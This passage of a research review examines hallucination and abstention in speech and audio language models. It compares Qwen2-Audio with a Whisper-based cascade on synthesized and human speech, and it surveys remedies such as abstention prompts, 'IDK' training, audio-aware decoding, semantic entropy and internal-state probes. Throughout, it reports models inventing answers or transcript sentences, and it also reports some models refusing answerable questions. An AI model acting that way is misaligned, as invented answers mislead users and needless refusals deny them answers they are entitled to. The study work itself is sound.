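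The text model Qwen3-8B graded the answers to answerable questions, and its grades matched human grades on 88 of 93 answers. The researchers at first used it only for the inference questions and graded the rest by comparing strings, which marked "thirty-two degrees Celsius" wrong because the answer key had "32 °C". Correcting this raised measured accuracy on the human-read set by up to 30 percentage points, and the published figures include the correction.

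### From synthesized to human speech

The table gives the results under the abstention prompt. As before, random abstention would give a sum of 100%.

| Set | System | Hallucination rate | Over-refusal rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesized | Qwen2-Audio | 17.5% | 61.7% | 79.2% |
| Synthesized | Cascade | 2.5% | 6.7% | 9.2% |
| Human-read | Qwen2-Audio | 69.8% | 0.7% | 70.5% |
| Human-read | Cascade | 67.7% | 11.3% | 79.0% |

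On the synthesized set, the cascade hallucinated once in 40 questions and rarely refused an answerable one. This suggested that the recordings contained enough information for a model to abstain, and that Qwen2-Audio's errors came from reasoning rather than speech recognition.

The cascade lost its advantage on the human-read set. It hallucinated about as often as Qwen2-Audio, refused more answerable questions and got fewer answers right (68.8%, compared with 79.4%). But this set differs from the synthesized one in its questions and passages as well as its speech, so the comparison alone doesn't identify the cause.

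### The same questions about both recordings

The paired set removes most of these differences.

| System and prompt | Hallucination, synthesized | Hallucination, human | Accuracy, synthesized | Accuracy, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, plain | 92.1% | 92.9% | 90.9% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio, abstention | 78.6% | 72.2% | 87.5% | 79.5% |
| Cascade, plain | 64.3% | 87.3% | 94.3% | 71.6% |
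| Cascade, abstention | 11.1% | 65.9% | 86.4% | 71.6% |

Both systems answered more questions correctly about synthesized speech than about human speech, but only the cascade was also better at abstaining. Nesterenko and colleagues don't report over-refusal rates for this set. Since a refusal counts against accuracy, the cascade refused at most 13.6% of the answerable questions about synthesized speech, so its 11.1% doesn't come from abstaining on every question.

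The researchers used McNemar's test to check whether chance could explain the cascade's change. The totals and the published disagreements give these counts for the 126 unanswerable questions:

| | Hallucinated with human speech | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated with synthesized speech | 11 | 3 |
| Did not | 72 | 40 |

Only the 75 questions on which the two results differ count in this test, and on 72 of them the cascade hallucinated with the human recording alone. If the kind of speech made no difference, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be

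2 × (1 + 75 + 2,775 + 67,525) / 2⁷⁵ ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁸

where the numbers in brackets count the ways of choosing 0, 1, 2 and 3 questions out of 75.

The true probability is larger, because several questions share each recording and one bad transcript can spoil them all. But the effect is real for these recordings. Even if the questions about a passage always succeeded or failed together, the 75 would count as about 15 independent questions (75 × 26/126), and a split of 14 to 1 or worse would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times.

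For Qwen2-Audio, hallucinations fell from 99 to 91 with human speech, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The test can't rule out a small effect, but it does rule out one close in size to the cascade's change.

### What happens to the original conclusion

Nesterenko and colleagues conclude that the cascade's early success measured how easy synthesized speech is to transcribe and was not evidence about hearing versus reasoning. They are right that it doesn't show cascades abstaining better in practice. On human speech, this one did not. (All three cascades that Wan and colleagues tested hallucinated less than their end-to-end counterparts on real recordings, but on only 17 questions.)

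However, their conclusion is too strong for Qwen2-Audio. On the synthesized half of the paired set, it answered 87.5% of the answerable questions correctly, so it evidently recognized most of the speech, but it still hallucinated on 78.6% of the unanswerable ones. The cascade abstained on most of those unanswerable questions when given the same thirty seconds, so the audio contained enough information to do so. This is better evidence than the original set provided that Qwen2-Audio fails after recognizing the speech, because on the original set it answered only a third of the questions about stated facts correctly, even under the plain prompt. The different text models may still explain part of the gap between the two systems.

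### Separating the questions from the speech

The paired set has the same kind of audio as the synthesized set and the same kind of questions as the human-read set, so Nesterenko and colleagues can change one factor at a time. Replacing the model-written questions with SQuAD 2.0 questions, still in synthesized speech, raised Qwen2-Audio's hallucination rate by 61.1 percentage points, from 17.5% to 78.6%. Switching to human speech then lowered it by 6.3 points. For the cascade, changing the questions added 8.6 points and changing the speech added 54.8. The researchers infer that the source of the questions accounts for Qwen2-Audio's result and the source of the speech accounts for the cascade's.

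The source of the questions very likely matters. The people who wrote SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions had to make them look answerable. The filter for the synthesized set removed unanswerable questions that reused words from the passage without introducing a new focus, and 8 of the 40 that remained were off topic. In 2018, Rajpurkar and colleagues compared human-written unanswerable questions with two automatically generated kinds. Their best system scored 67.6 out of 100 with the human-written questions, and 83.0 and 89.6 with the generated ones.

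The figure of 61.1 points is much less certain because, as Nesterenko and colleagues acknowledge, the passages and the length of the recordings also changed. Results on the answerable questions show how much this could matter. Under the abstention prompt, Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on questions about stated facts was 23.3% in the synthesized set and 87.5% in the paired set. Both sets took these questions from SQuAD and used synthesized speech, so those factors cannot explain the 64-point difference.

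The researchers attribute the result to the uncut recordings, but only one of the 24 answers they could locate in the transcripts came after the thirty-second limit, so missing answers explain little of it. Whatever the cause, Qwen2-Audio abstained on 61.7% of the answerable questions in the synthesized set and on at most 12.5% in the paired set. Part of the 61.1 points therefore probably reflects a general drop in abstention. Asking the model-written questions about recordings cut to thirty seconds would show how large that part is.

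The cascade's 8.6-point difference is between 1 hallucination in 40 and 14 in 126, which could be due to chance. The 54.8-point difference is the only large effect that the paired design isolates.

### How a recognition error becomes evidence

A worse transcript makes a model more likely to answer, whereas a person given a garbled text might be more cautious. A recognizer such as Whisper usually replaces a word it can't recognize with another real word, so the transcript gives the text model no sign of the error.

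For example, when "Ontario" replaces "Monterey", the error mentioned earlier, the transcript seems to contain the answer to a question about Ontario, which the speaker never mentioned. Errors can also remove the detail that makes a question unanswerable. Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 100 of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions and found that 21 depended on a swapped name, number or date, 20 on an antonym and 9 on a negation. One passage gives a sea level projection from a Third Assessment Report, and the question asks for the projection in the fourth. If the recognizer drops "Third", nothing in the transcript contradicts the question.

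Li and colleagues (2018) give an example of false evidence. Their speech recognizer transcribed "the Riverside-San Bernardino area" as "Riverside San Bernardino harry". When asked who considers Los Angeles County a separate metropolitan area, the text model answered "riverside san bernardino harry", apparently because the word "who" led it to favor a person's name. The transcript also contained the correct answer, the United States Census Bureau.

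An error in transcribing a spoken question can do the same damage. In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, Jung and Choi (2026) converted 1,500 Korean questions to synthetic speech, added noise and transcribed them with Whisper. The text models received each transcribed question with the correct written passage. In one transcript, a question about the calendar of the Qing dynasty became one about the calendar of "the first dynasty". Four text models of different ability all lost about a third of their score in the loudest noise, which suggests that the information was lost before the question reached them.

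These examples make the mechanism plausible, but they don't prove that it caused the 72 new hallucinations. Nesterenko and colleagues found the Monterey error while checking answerable questions, and they don't report word error rates or trace individual hallucinations to transcription errors. The text model saw only transcripts, so something in them must have changed its behavior. Giving it the original written passages, cut at the same point, would show whether correct wording restores its ability to abstain. The researchers have released their data, so others could run this test.

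The size of the effect may also depend on the recognizer. Lin and colleagues tried two recognizers on NMSQA. One had a word error rate of 15.6% on synthesized speech and 61.7% on human speech, while the other had 10.5% and 11.3%. The synthesized and human recordings cover different passages, but this can hardly explain a large gap that appears with only one recognizer. The cascade's answer score fell from 56.7 on synthesized speech to 17.3 on human speech with the first recognizer, but only from 65.7 to 64.2 with the second. Nesterenko and colleagues used only the medium-sized Whisper recognizer, so a better one might have kept more of the cascade's advantage.

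It is also unclear whether replacing a cascade with an end-to-end model avoids the problem. In Jung and Choi's test, Qwen2.5-Omni did better than a cascade with nearly the same text model, and its lead grew from 3.7 points on clean speech to 11.2 in the loudest noise. But in English, Billa found that background voices hurt end-to-end models more than cascades. Neither study included unanswerable questions.

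### Recognizers that write words nobody said

A recognizer can also invent whole sentences. Whisper generates text one token at a time, as a language model does, and it tends to continue with something fluent when the audio carries little information. If it fills a pause in the ferry announcement with "The café on board is closed" and a text model then reports the closure, the error is the recognizer's, because the text model's answer matches its transcript.

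*Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) found invented sentences in Whisper's transcripts of 4 out of 16 conversations. In one, a woman described her mother's death, and Whisper added the German for "My wife, whom I loved so much." The same year, Koenecke and colleagues examined more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of speech recordings for research on the language disorder aphasia. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026), about 1% of Whisper's transcripts in that study contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of those inventions were harmful, for example because they implied violence or false authority. Whisper invented text more often for speakers with longer pauses.

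Invented text is far more common when the audio contains no speech. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) found that certain invented phrases recur. Later measurements of Whisper large-v3 vary widely. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a hallucination rate of 86.88% on sounds without speech. Zolkepli found words in the transcripts of 61.9% of 42 silent clips, 97.0% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. All three of Zolkepli's figures rise to 100% if a lone full stop also counts as output, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing what was counted.

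Newer recognizers make the same mistake, though perhaps less often. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of a set of noise recordings, and a version of Qwen2-Audio trained further for transcription did so for 35.5%. End-to-end models also invent words when asked to transcribe real speech. In *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026), Qwen2-Audio and Voxtral rarely did this with parliamentary speeches, but did so at rates of up to 20% with noisier telephone calls.

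Invented sentences probably explain little of the cascade's failure on human speech, because the recordings were of people reading prepared text. Ordinary misrecognition is the more likely cause. Zolkepli searched existing collections for runaway repetition and for words transcribed where a detector found no speech. These failures appeared in 54.70% of clips from AudioSet, which contains noisy YouTube audio, and 2.94% of clips from meetings, but only 0.01% of clips from a collection of curated read speech. Invention could matter much more in a voicemail with long pauses or background music.

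### Other voices, models and prompts

All the synthesized speech in the paired set came from one system, in a dataset published in 2018. Another voice might have produced a gap much smaller than 54.8 points, because the difficulty of recognizing synthesized speech depends on the synthesizer and how it is used. Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Twins*, made synthesized copies of 507 Turkish recordings and ran both versions through several recognizers. With the standard voice of one synthesizer, XTTS, the average word error rate was 5.7 points lower than on the real recordings. When XTTS imitated the original speakers, the rate was about the same as on real speech, and adding the background noise and microphone characteristics of the originals made it 5.2 points higher. With another synthesizer, VoxCPM2, the rate was 10.2 points lower than on real speech even when it imitated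 the speakers.

Nesterenko and colleagues write that others had named synthesized speech as a limitation but had not measured its effect. But Gosai, Vuong and colleagues (2025), in *Audio MultiChallenge*, had measured an effect on general performance in conversation tasks, though not on abstention. They transcribed the user's side of 385 unscripted conversations and had a synthesizer read it back. Models that replied in text did 7.5% better in relative terms with the synthesized version, and models that replied in speech did 2.5% worse. Some benchmarks, such as *VIBE* (2026), a test of social bias, avoid the problem by using human recordings.

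Two smaller checks found little difference between human and synthesized speech. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) compared synthesized and human readings of 100 mathematics problems. Qwen2-Audio scored 47% with the synthesizer and between 47% and 51% with three human readers. In *VoxPrivacy* (2026), a test of whether models protect private information, results on 586 human recordings closely followed those on synthesized speech. Qwen2-Audio's steady hallucination rate in the paired set fits these findings. Neither check compared human and synthesized speech for a cascade, the type of system in which the large change occurred.

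The other limits make it hard to say how far the paired result extends. Both systems use Qwen models with about seven billion parameters, and neither represents the best models of late 2026. The researchers tried only two prompts, and the cascade's rates depended heavily on the prompt. The abstention prompt cut its hallucination rate by 53.2 points with synthesized speech but by only 21.4 points with human speech. A different wording could change both the rates and the gap between them.

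All the recordings are also readings of written English. Spontaneous speech contains hesitations and corrections that someone reading Wikipedia aloud doesn't produce. In the conversations that Gosai and colleagues used, synthesized speech helped models replying in text most on tasks where users corrected themselves. A recording of an announcer saying "pier four, no, pier five" would test whether a model notices the correction, but none of the three sets deliberately includes such a case.

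## Trials of remedies: prompts, training, decoding and prediction before answering

Researchers have tried to reduce unsupported answers by changing the prompt, retraining the model, adjusting its word scores as it writes, and predicting hallucinations before it answers. Most of these remedies worked to some degree in the tests their developers chose. Few trials also counted how many good answers were lost, and without that count a remedy can look successful just because it makes a model refuse more often.

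### Permission to abstain, and reasoning first

The simplest remedy is an extra sentence in the prompt. Kuan and Lee added an instruction to choose "None of the above" if no listed answer seemed right, and every model they tested on AQUA-Bench improved. In a separate trial, they asked three models to reason step by step about whether the question could be answered from the recording before choosing an option. The table shows how often each model chose "None of the above" when the right option was missing, first without reasoning and then with it. It includes only questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form.

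| Questions | Qwen2.5-Omni | Audio Flamingo 3 | BALSa-MA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 20.5% to 59.1% | 0.7% to 31.9% | 74.9% to 96.9% |
| Human sounds | 7.2% to 51.8% | 0.0% to 69.1% | 28.6% to 60.4% |
| Instruments | 22.1% to 76.6% | 0.5% to 60.3% | 39.7% to 64.2% |
| MMAU | 28.3% to 59.3% | 48.5% to 68.6% | 70.7% to 74.5% |

Kuan and Lee conclude that the models can already recognize unanswerable questions but pick a listed option by default. But both prompts also suggest that the right answer may be missing, which could make a model choose "None of the above" more often on every question. The trial can't rule this out because there is no over-refusal rate for either prompt. The original questions apparently don't offer that option, and the published scores on them are identical with and without reasoning, so Kuan and Lee probably didn't rerun them.

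Reasoning can also lower accuracy on ordinary questions. In *Walking Through Uncertainty*, Kuan, Huang and Lee (2026) had models describe a recording and then reason about it before answering. On MMAU, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B from 71% to 75% but lowered that of Audio Flamingo 3 from 75% to 65%. On the harder MMAR test, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B fell from 59% to 54% and Audio Flamingo 3 from 56% to 47%. The prompt was different from the one used on AQUA-Bench, so the loss of accuracy there could be different.

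The same permission to abstain can affect models very differently. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Large Audio Language Model*, added a sentence to MMAU questions telling models to output "IDK" if they didn't know the answer. On the speech questions, Qwen-Audio-Chat refused 0.3%, Qwen2-Audio 14.4% and SALMONN 84.4%. SALMONN's accuracy fell from 30.6% to 8.4%. This makes it more likely that SALMONN's low hallucination count on the 17 questions from Wan and colleagues partly reflected a general tendency to refuse.

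A prompt that works on one set of questions may also have little effect on another. Even with the abstention prompt, Qwen2-Audio hallucinated on 69.8% of the unanswerable questions that Nesterenko and colleagues asked about human recordings.

### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Ma and colleagues also trained Qwen2-Audio to refuse. They had the model answer each training question five times and replaced the original answer with "IDK" unless all five attempts were right. This changed the answers to 63.5% of the questions. They then trained a small set of added parameters on the resulting question set, using one type of audio for training and the other types for testing.

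They compared this training with three methods that require no training: the "IDK" prompt, step-by-step reasoning with permission to say "IDK", and a "task agent" that has the model transcribe the speech before answering. From the published rates, which fit a set of 333 speech questions, one can calculate how many right and wrong answers each method turned into refusals.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Right answers refused | Wrong answers refused |
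|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 169 | 164 | 0 | 0 |
| "IDK" prompt | 146 | 139 | 22 | 26 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 149 | 133 | 21 | 30 |
| Transcribing first | 154 | 134 | 15 | 30 |
| Training on environmental sounds | 163 | 121 | 14 | 35 |
| Training on music | 156 | 133 | 16 | 28 |

The "IDK" prompt made Qwen2-Audio refuse 13.0% of the questions it had answered correctly and 15.9% of those it had got wrong. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the refusals were close to random. After training on environmental sounds, the model refused 8.3% of the first group and 21.3% of the second, a difference much too large to be due to chance. These counts support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that the ability to say "I don't know" transfers between types of audio, but the transfer was modest because the trained model still gave 121 wrong answers.

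Their measure of success, the Reliability Gain Index, is meant to expose random refusal:

index = log₁₀(share of wrong answers no longer wrong / share of right answers no longer right)

Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 50 wrong, and then refuses 10 of each at random. An older reliability score, which combines accuracy with the share of questions not answered wrongly, rises from 50% to 56%. The new index is log₁₀(20%/20%) = 0, which correctly shows no gain.

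The index has two weaknesses. It depends only on a ratio, so a model that refuses two questions it had answered wrongly for every one it had answered correctly gets the same value whether it refuses three questions or three hundred. It also mixes refusals with answers that changed for other reasons. With the "IDK" prompt, 29 answers changed from wrong to right and 30 from right to wrong, a total of 59, compared with 48 refusals.

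Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, separate these effects. Their study uses text models and factual questions, but the accounting works for any test:

errors after = errors before − (wrong answers corrected − right answers spoiled) − wrong answers refused

This gives 164 − (29 − 30) − 26 = 139 errors for the "IDK" prompt and 164 − (35 − 27) − 35 = 121 for training on environmental sounds. The two versions refused almost the same number of questions (48 and 49), so they can be compared directly. Training led to 18 fewer errors than the prompt, 9 from better answers and 9 from better-chosen refusals.

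In text question answering, Zhang and colleagues found that better answers explained even more of the improvement. They compared TruthRL, a training method that rewards a correct answer with one point, an abstention with zero and an error with minus one, with an unchanged model whose least confident answers were withheld. When both methods answered the same number of questions and the withholding method used a strong measure of confidence, about 84% of each method's refusals replaced answers that would have been wrong. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers.

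They therefore trained models only for accuracy and then withheld answers below a confidence threshold. At the same answer rate, this method's average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, although it did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. It also let them choose how often the model answered. TruthRL's answer rate barely changed when they retrained it with different rewards for abstaining, even though a different reward should in theory change how confident the model must be for answering to have a higher expected reward than abstaining.

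Ma et al. and Zhang et al. both count a refusal as good when it replaces a wrong answer, which is a different aim from recognizing that a recording lacks the answer. The MMAU questions have answers, and Qwen2-Audio learned to output "IDK" for the ones that were difficult for it. It might still invent a crossing time for the ferry if the question resembled an easy one. Working with text, Gu et al. trained models directly on questions with missing information. The models abstained much more often, but their accuracy on complete questions fell by five percentage points.

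### Training on what is absent

DeSTA2 was trained only to describe what was in a recording, so its training did not teach it to detect what was missing. Kuan and Lee (2025), in *Teaching Audio-Aware Large Language Models What Does Not Hear*, tried to fix this in a similar system for general sounds. They gave Llama 3.1 a written description of each recording, such as a woman talking near pouring water. Llama then described the sounds present and, in separate examples, listed absent sounds, such as a passing car or a barking dog. As with DeSTA2, they then trained only an adapter, so that the system reproduced Llama's text from the recording itself.

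The system answered test questions such as "Is there a car horn sound in the audio?" The published scores suggest that the correct answer to about half of the questions was "yes", so the rates of wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers can be estimated.

| Training examples | Accuracy | Said "yes" to an absent sound | Said "yes" to a present sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present sounds only | 66.3% | about 58% | about 91% |
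| Present and absent sounds | 77.5% | about 36% | about 91% |

Both versions had the same number of training examples. Including absent sounds in the examples reduced hallucination by more than a third without making the system miss more of the sounds that were present. This is the best result among the remedies here whose drawbacks can be estimated, but it depended on which model generated the examples. When Gemini 1.5 Pro generated them instead of Llama, accuracy was only 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

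Kuan and Lee note that hallucination about speech is still relatively little studied. A speech version of the training would probably be harder to build. Absent sounds are easy to list, but for speech the training would have to cover details that a speaker could plausibly have mentioned and didn't, such as the length of the ferry crossing. Each example would also have to be checked against the recording, because a transcript error could make a detail the speaker gave seem absent.

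### Subtracting the guess made without audio

Audio-aware decoding changes how a model chooses its words and needs no training. At each step, a language model gives every possible next word a score. The method calculates these scores twice, with the recording and without it. Words that score well without the recording are probably guesses from the question or from general knowledge, so the method subtracts those scores. Soi and colleagues used these weights:

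new score = 2 × score with the recording − score without it

Suppose the base language model has learned that the Arran ferry usually leaves from pier two, but today's announcement names pier four. The scores for the pier number might be:

| Word | With the recording | Without it | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| two | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| four | 2.6 | 0.5 | 4.7 |

Before the subtraction, the model gives "two" a probability of 60% and "four" 40%. Afterwards, "four" has 82% and "two" 18%, because the recording raised the score of "four" much more than that of "two".

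*Reducing Object Hallucination in Large Audio-Language Models via Audio-Aware Decoding* (2025) introduced audio-aware decoding and reported F1 gains of 0.118 to 0.281, but tested hallucination only with yes/no questions about sounds. Soi and colleagues tried the method on MISHAP-Bench's open-ended questions. The table gives hallucination rates on speech before and after applying it.

| Model | Context | Knowledge | All speech |
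|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 29.4% to 20.6% | 31.3% to 26.6% | 30.4% to 23.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 37.2% to 25.2% | 18.1% to 20.1% | 27.7% to 22.7% |
| Kimi-Audio | 30.9% to 23.4% | 35.4% to 17.9% | 33.1% to 20.6% |
| Covo-Audio | 46.6% to 30.1% | 43.0% to 33.4% | 44.8% to 31.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 38.0% to 22.5% | 56.8% to 37.1% | 47.4% to 29.8% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 48.5% to 27.1% | 63.8% to 44.9% | 56.2% to 36.0% |
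| Step-Audio 2 mini | 58.0% to 45.6% | 66.8% to 58.4% | 62.4% to 52.0% |
| MiMo-Audio | 63.9% to 51.0% | 68.3% to 47.0% | 66.1% to 49.0% |

All eight models hallucinated less overall about what the recording contained. Only Qwen2.5-Omni got worse on knowledge questions, and the change was small enough that it may be due to chance. However, its context hallucinations about environmental sounds rose from 50.6% to 64.4%, so the method can increase hallucination for some models and types of audio.

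The subtraction may not account for all of the improvement, because Soi and colleagues also added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to focus on the audio. The runs without mitigation apparently lacked this sentence. Running the models with the sentence but without the subtraction would show how much the sentence contributed.

The method could also discourage abstention. The first word of a refusal may score highly when the model has no recording, and so lose the most in the subtraction. For example, if a passenger asks how long the crossing takes, the first word of a refusal might score 2.8 with the recording and 3.5 without it, while an invented duration scores 2.5 and 2.4. The model would normally decline, but the method changes the scores to 2.1 for the refusal and 2.6 for the invention, so the model would give the invented duration. This might be why Qwen2.5-Omni, which had abstained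 on about three quarters of the speech knowledge questions, did slightly worse on them with the method. Soi and colleagues don't report how often models abstained with the method, and their benchmark doesn't measure over-refusal, so we can't check for this risk or the opposite one.

They also adapted three related methods from work on text and images. The first subtracts the scores that a model gives when noise corrupts the recording. It reduced context hallucinations about speech in all eight models, though usually by less than audio-aware decoding. The second subtracts scores from a middle layer of the model. The third subtracts the scores that the model gives when told to ignore the audio. It acts only when the model is uncertain about the next word, so it cannot correct a hallucination that the model is confident about. The second and third methods increased context hallucinations about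 speech in every model.

All four methods require access to a model's internal scores. Soi and colleagues therefore could not apply them to Gemini 3.7 Flash, and a company that builds on a commercial model may not be able to use them either.

### Spotting a hallucination from disagreement

A system could also leave the model as it is and withhold answers that are likely to be hallucinations. One warning sign is disagreement among several answers to the same question. Semantic entropy measures it by grouping the answers by meaning. In its simplest form, where p is the share of answers in each group,

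semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

Suppose an assistant answers the ferry-crossing question ten times. If it gives 55 minutes five times, an hour three times and 40 minutes twice, the entropy is 1.03. If it gives 55 minutes all ten times, in different words, the entropy is zero.

Nesterenko and colleagues tested whether semantic entropy could predict which of 235 unanswerable questions Qwen2-Audio would answer anyway. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen question the model answers gets a higher score than a randomly chosen question it doesn't answer. Chance gives an AUROC of 0.5, and semantic entropy achieved 0.506, with a 95% interval of 0.405 to 0.600.

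They explain this by the model's consistency. For 92% of the questions, all ten samples received the same verdict, which they describe as the model inventing the same answer every time. But a verdict records only whether a reply was a hallucination, so the verdicts would also match if the model invented ten different names or refused ten times. A more basic problem is that semantic entropy can't separate a confident hallucination from a confident abstention. It is zero whether the model invents the same crossing time ten times or declines to answer ten times.

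Semantic entropy looks much better in tests by Kuan and colleagues, who used it to separate right answers from wrong ones on AQUA-Bench. They also tested P(True), in which the model judges whether the recording supports its own answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Semantic entropy, AUROC | P(True), AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 68% | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 76% | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 18% | 0.83 | 0.89 |

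These results are compatible with the chance score on speech because the tasks differ. On a multiple-choice question, a model may switch between a wrong animal and "None of the above" from one sample to the next, which raises entropy. If it consistently chooses "None of the above", entropy is low and the answer counts as correct. On open questions about speech, however, Qwen2-Audio rarely switched between answering and declining.

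A system with a high AUROC can still be unreliable. Audio Flamingo 3 has the highest scores in the table, but if it withheld its least certain answers, only 40% of the rest would be correct, averaged over all possible cut-offs. P(True) was useful for the larger Qwen model but close to chance for the smaller one, so developers would have to test any such measure on their own model.

### Reading the model's internal state

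A probe is a small, separate model that makes a prediction from the numbers inside a language model. An earlier study on text, *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), trained simple linear probes on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions about written passages. On SQuAD 2.0, the replies of a model called Flan-UL2 scored 46.3 (F1, out of 100) at detecting unanswerable questions, while a probe on its internal state scored 90.4. The internal state evidently contained information about answerability that the replies did not reflect.

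A hint in the prompt that the question might be unanswerable raised the score for the replies to 92.3, almost the same as the probe's. But across the models and datasets, such hints lowered F1 on the answerable questions by an average of 8.3%. In an experiment where Slobodkin and colleagues erased the information that their probe relied on, Flan-UL2's score for detecting unanswerable questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2. This is evidence that the model had been using at least some of that information.

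Nesterenko and colleagues applied the idea to speech. Their probe uses Qwen2-Audio's internal state, taken after the model has processed the recording and the question but before it starts to answer, to predict what share of ten sampled answers will be wrong. This requires one pass through the model, while semantic entropy requires ten complete answers. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.773, with an interval of 0.671 to 0.863.

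The result is promising but uncertain. The model avoided hallucinating on only 25 of the 235 questions, which is why the interval is so wide. The researchers also reported the best of 16 combinations of layer and position, which tends to exaggerate performance.

 

Still, the best result was not isolated, as four of the 16 combinations scored between 0.73 and 0.78 and the rest scored 0.71 or lower. Combinations that used only the audio part of the internal state scored at most about 0.57, so the useful signal seems to arise where the model combines the recording with the question.

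The larger problem is that Nesterenko and colleagues trained and tested the probe only on unanswerable questions. Any answer to such a question is wrong, so the probe may have learned only to predict whether Qwen2-Audio will answer. Under the plain prompt, the model answered all 141 answerable questions in the human-read set. Withholding every reply the probe flagged might therefore block many good answers too. The researchers did not test the probe as a filter, so its over-refusal rate is unknown.

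They left out answerable questions partly to stop the probe from scoring well just by detecting whether a question was answerable. But a filter needs to make that distinction, using the evidence rather than quirks of wording. Slobodkin and colleagues trained their probes to do this for text. A more useful test would train a probe on both answerable and unanswerable questions about speech, then count the hallucinations it prevents and the good answers it blocks.

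### No measurements of altered options

None of these trials measured how often models altered the answer options. MISHAP-Bench and the test by Nesterenko and colleagues have no options to alter, and the questions about absent sounds call only for "yes" or "no". On AQUA-Bench, Kuan and Lee extracted answers with text patterns and did not report whether the answers matched the wording of the options.

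Ma and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini match each reply to one of the options or to "IDK". It would probably match the reply "(B) Net" to the option "Nexi", which would hide the alteration. The matching raised Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on speech from 42.0% to 50.8%, so 29 more of the 333 replies counted as correct. Some of those 29 may have been altered options, and others may have been longer replies or harmless rewordings.

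Such replies may have counted as failures in their training labels. Qwen2-Audio failed all five attempts at 50.2% of the questions, yet after the matching it got only 44.4% wrong in a single attempt. The labels therefore probably came from a stricter comparison of the wording. If so, the training taught the model to refuse some questions where it had chosen the right option but worded it differently.

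Researchers could measure how a remedy affects altered options by comparing the wording of stored replies with the options, before and after the remedy. Permission to abstain might help if models alter options to supply a right answer missing from the list, because they could choose "None of the above" instead. But Wan and colleagues' prompt already gave that permission, and Llama 3 and DeSTA2 still altered the options.
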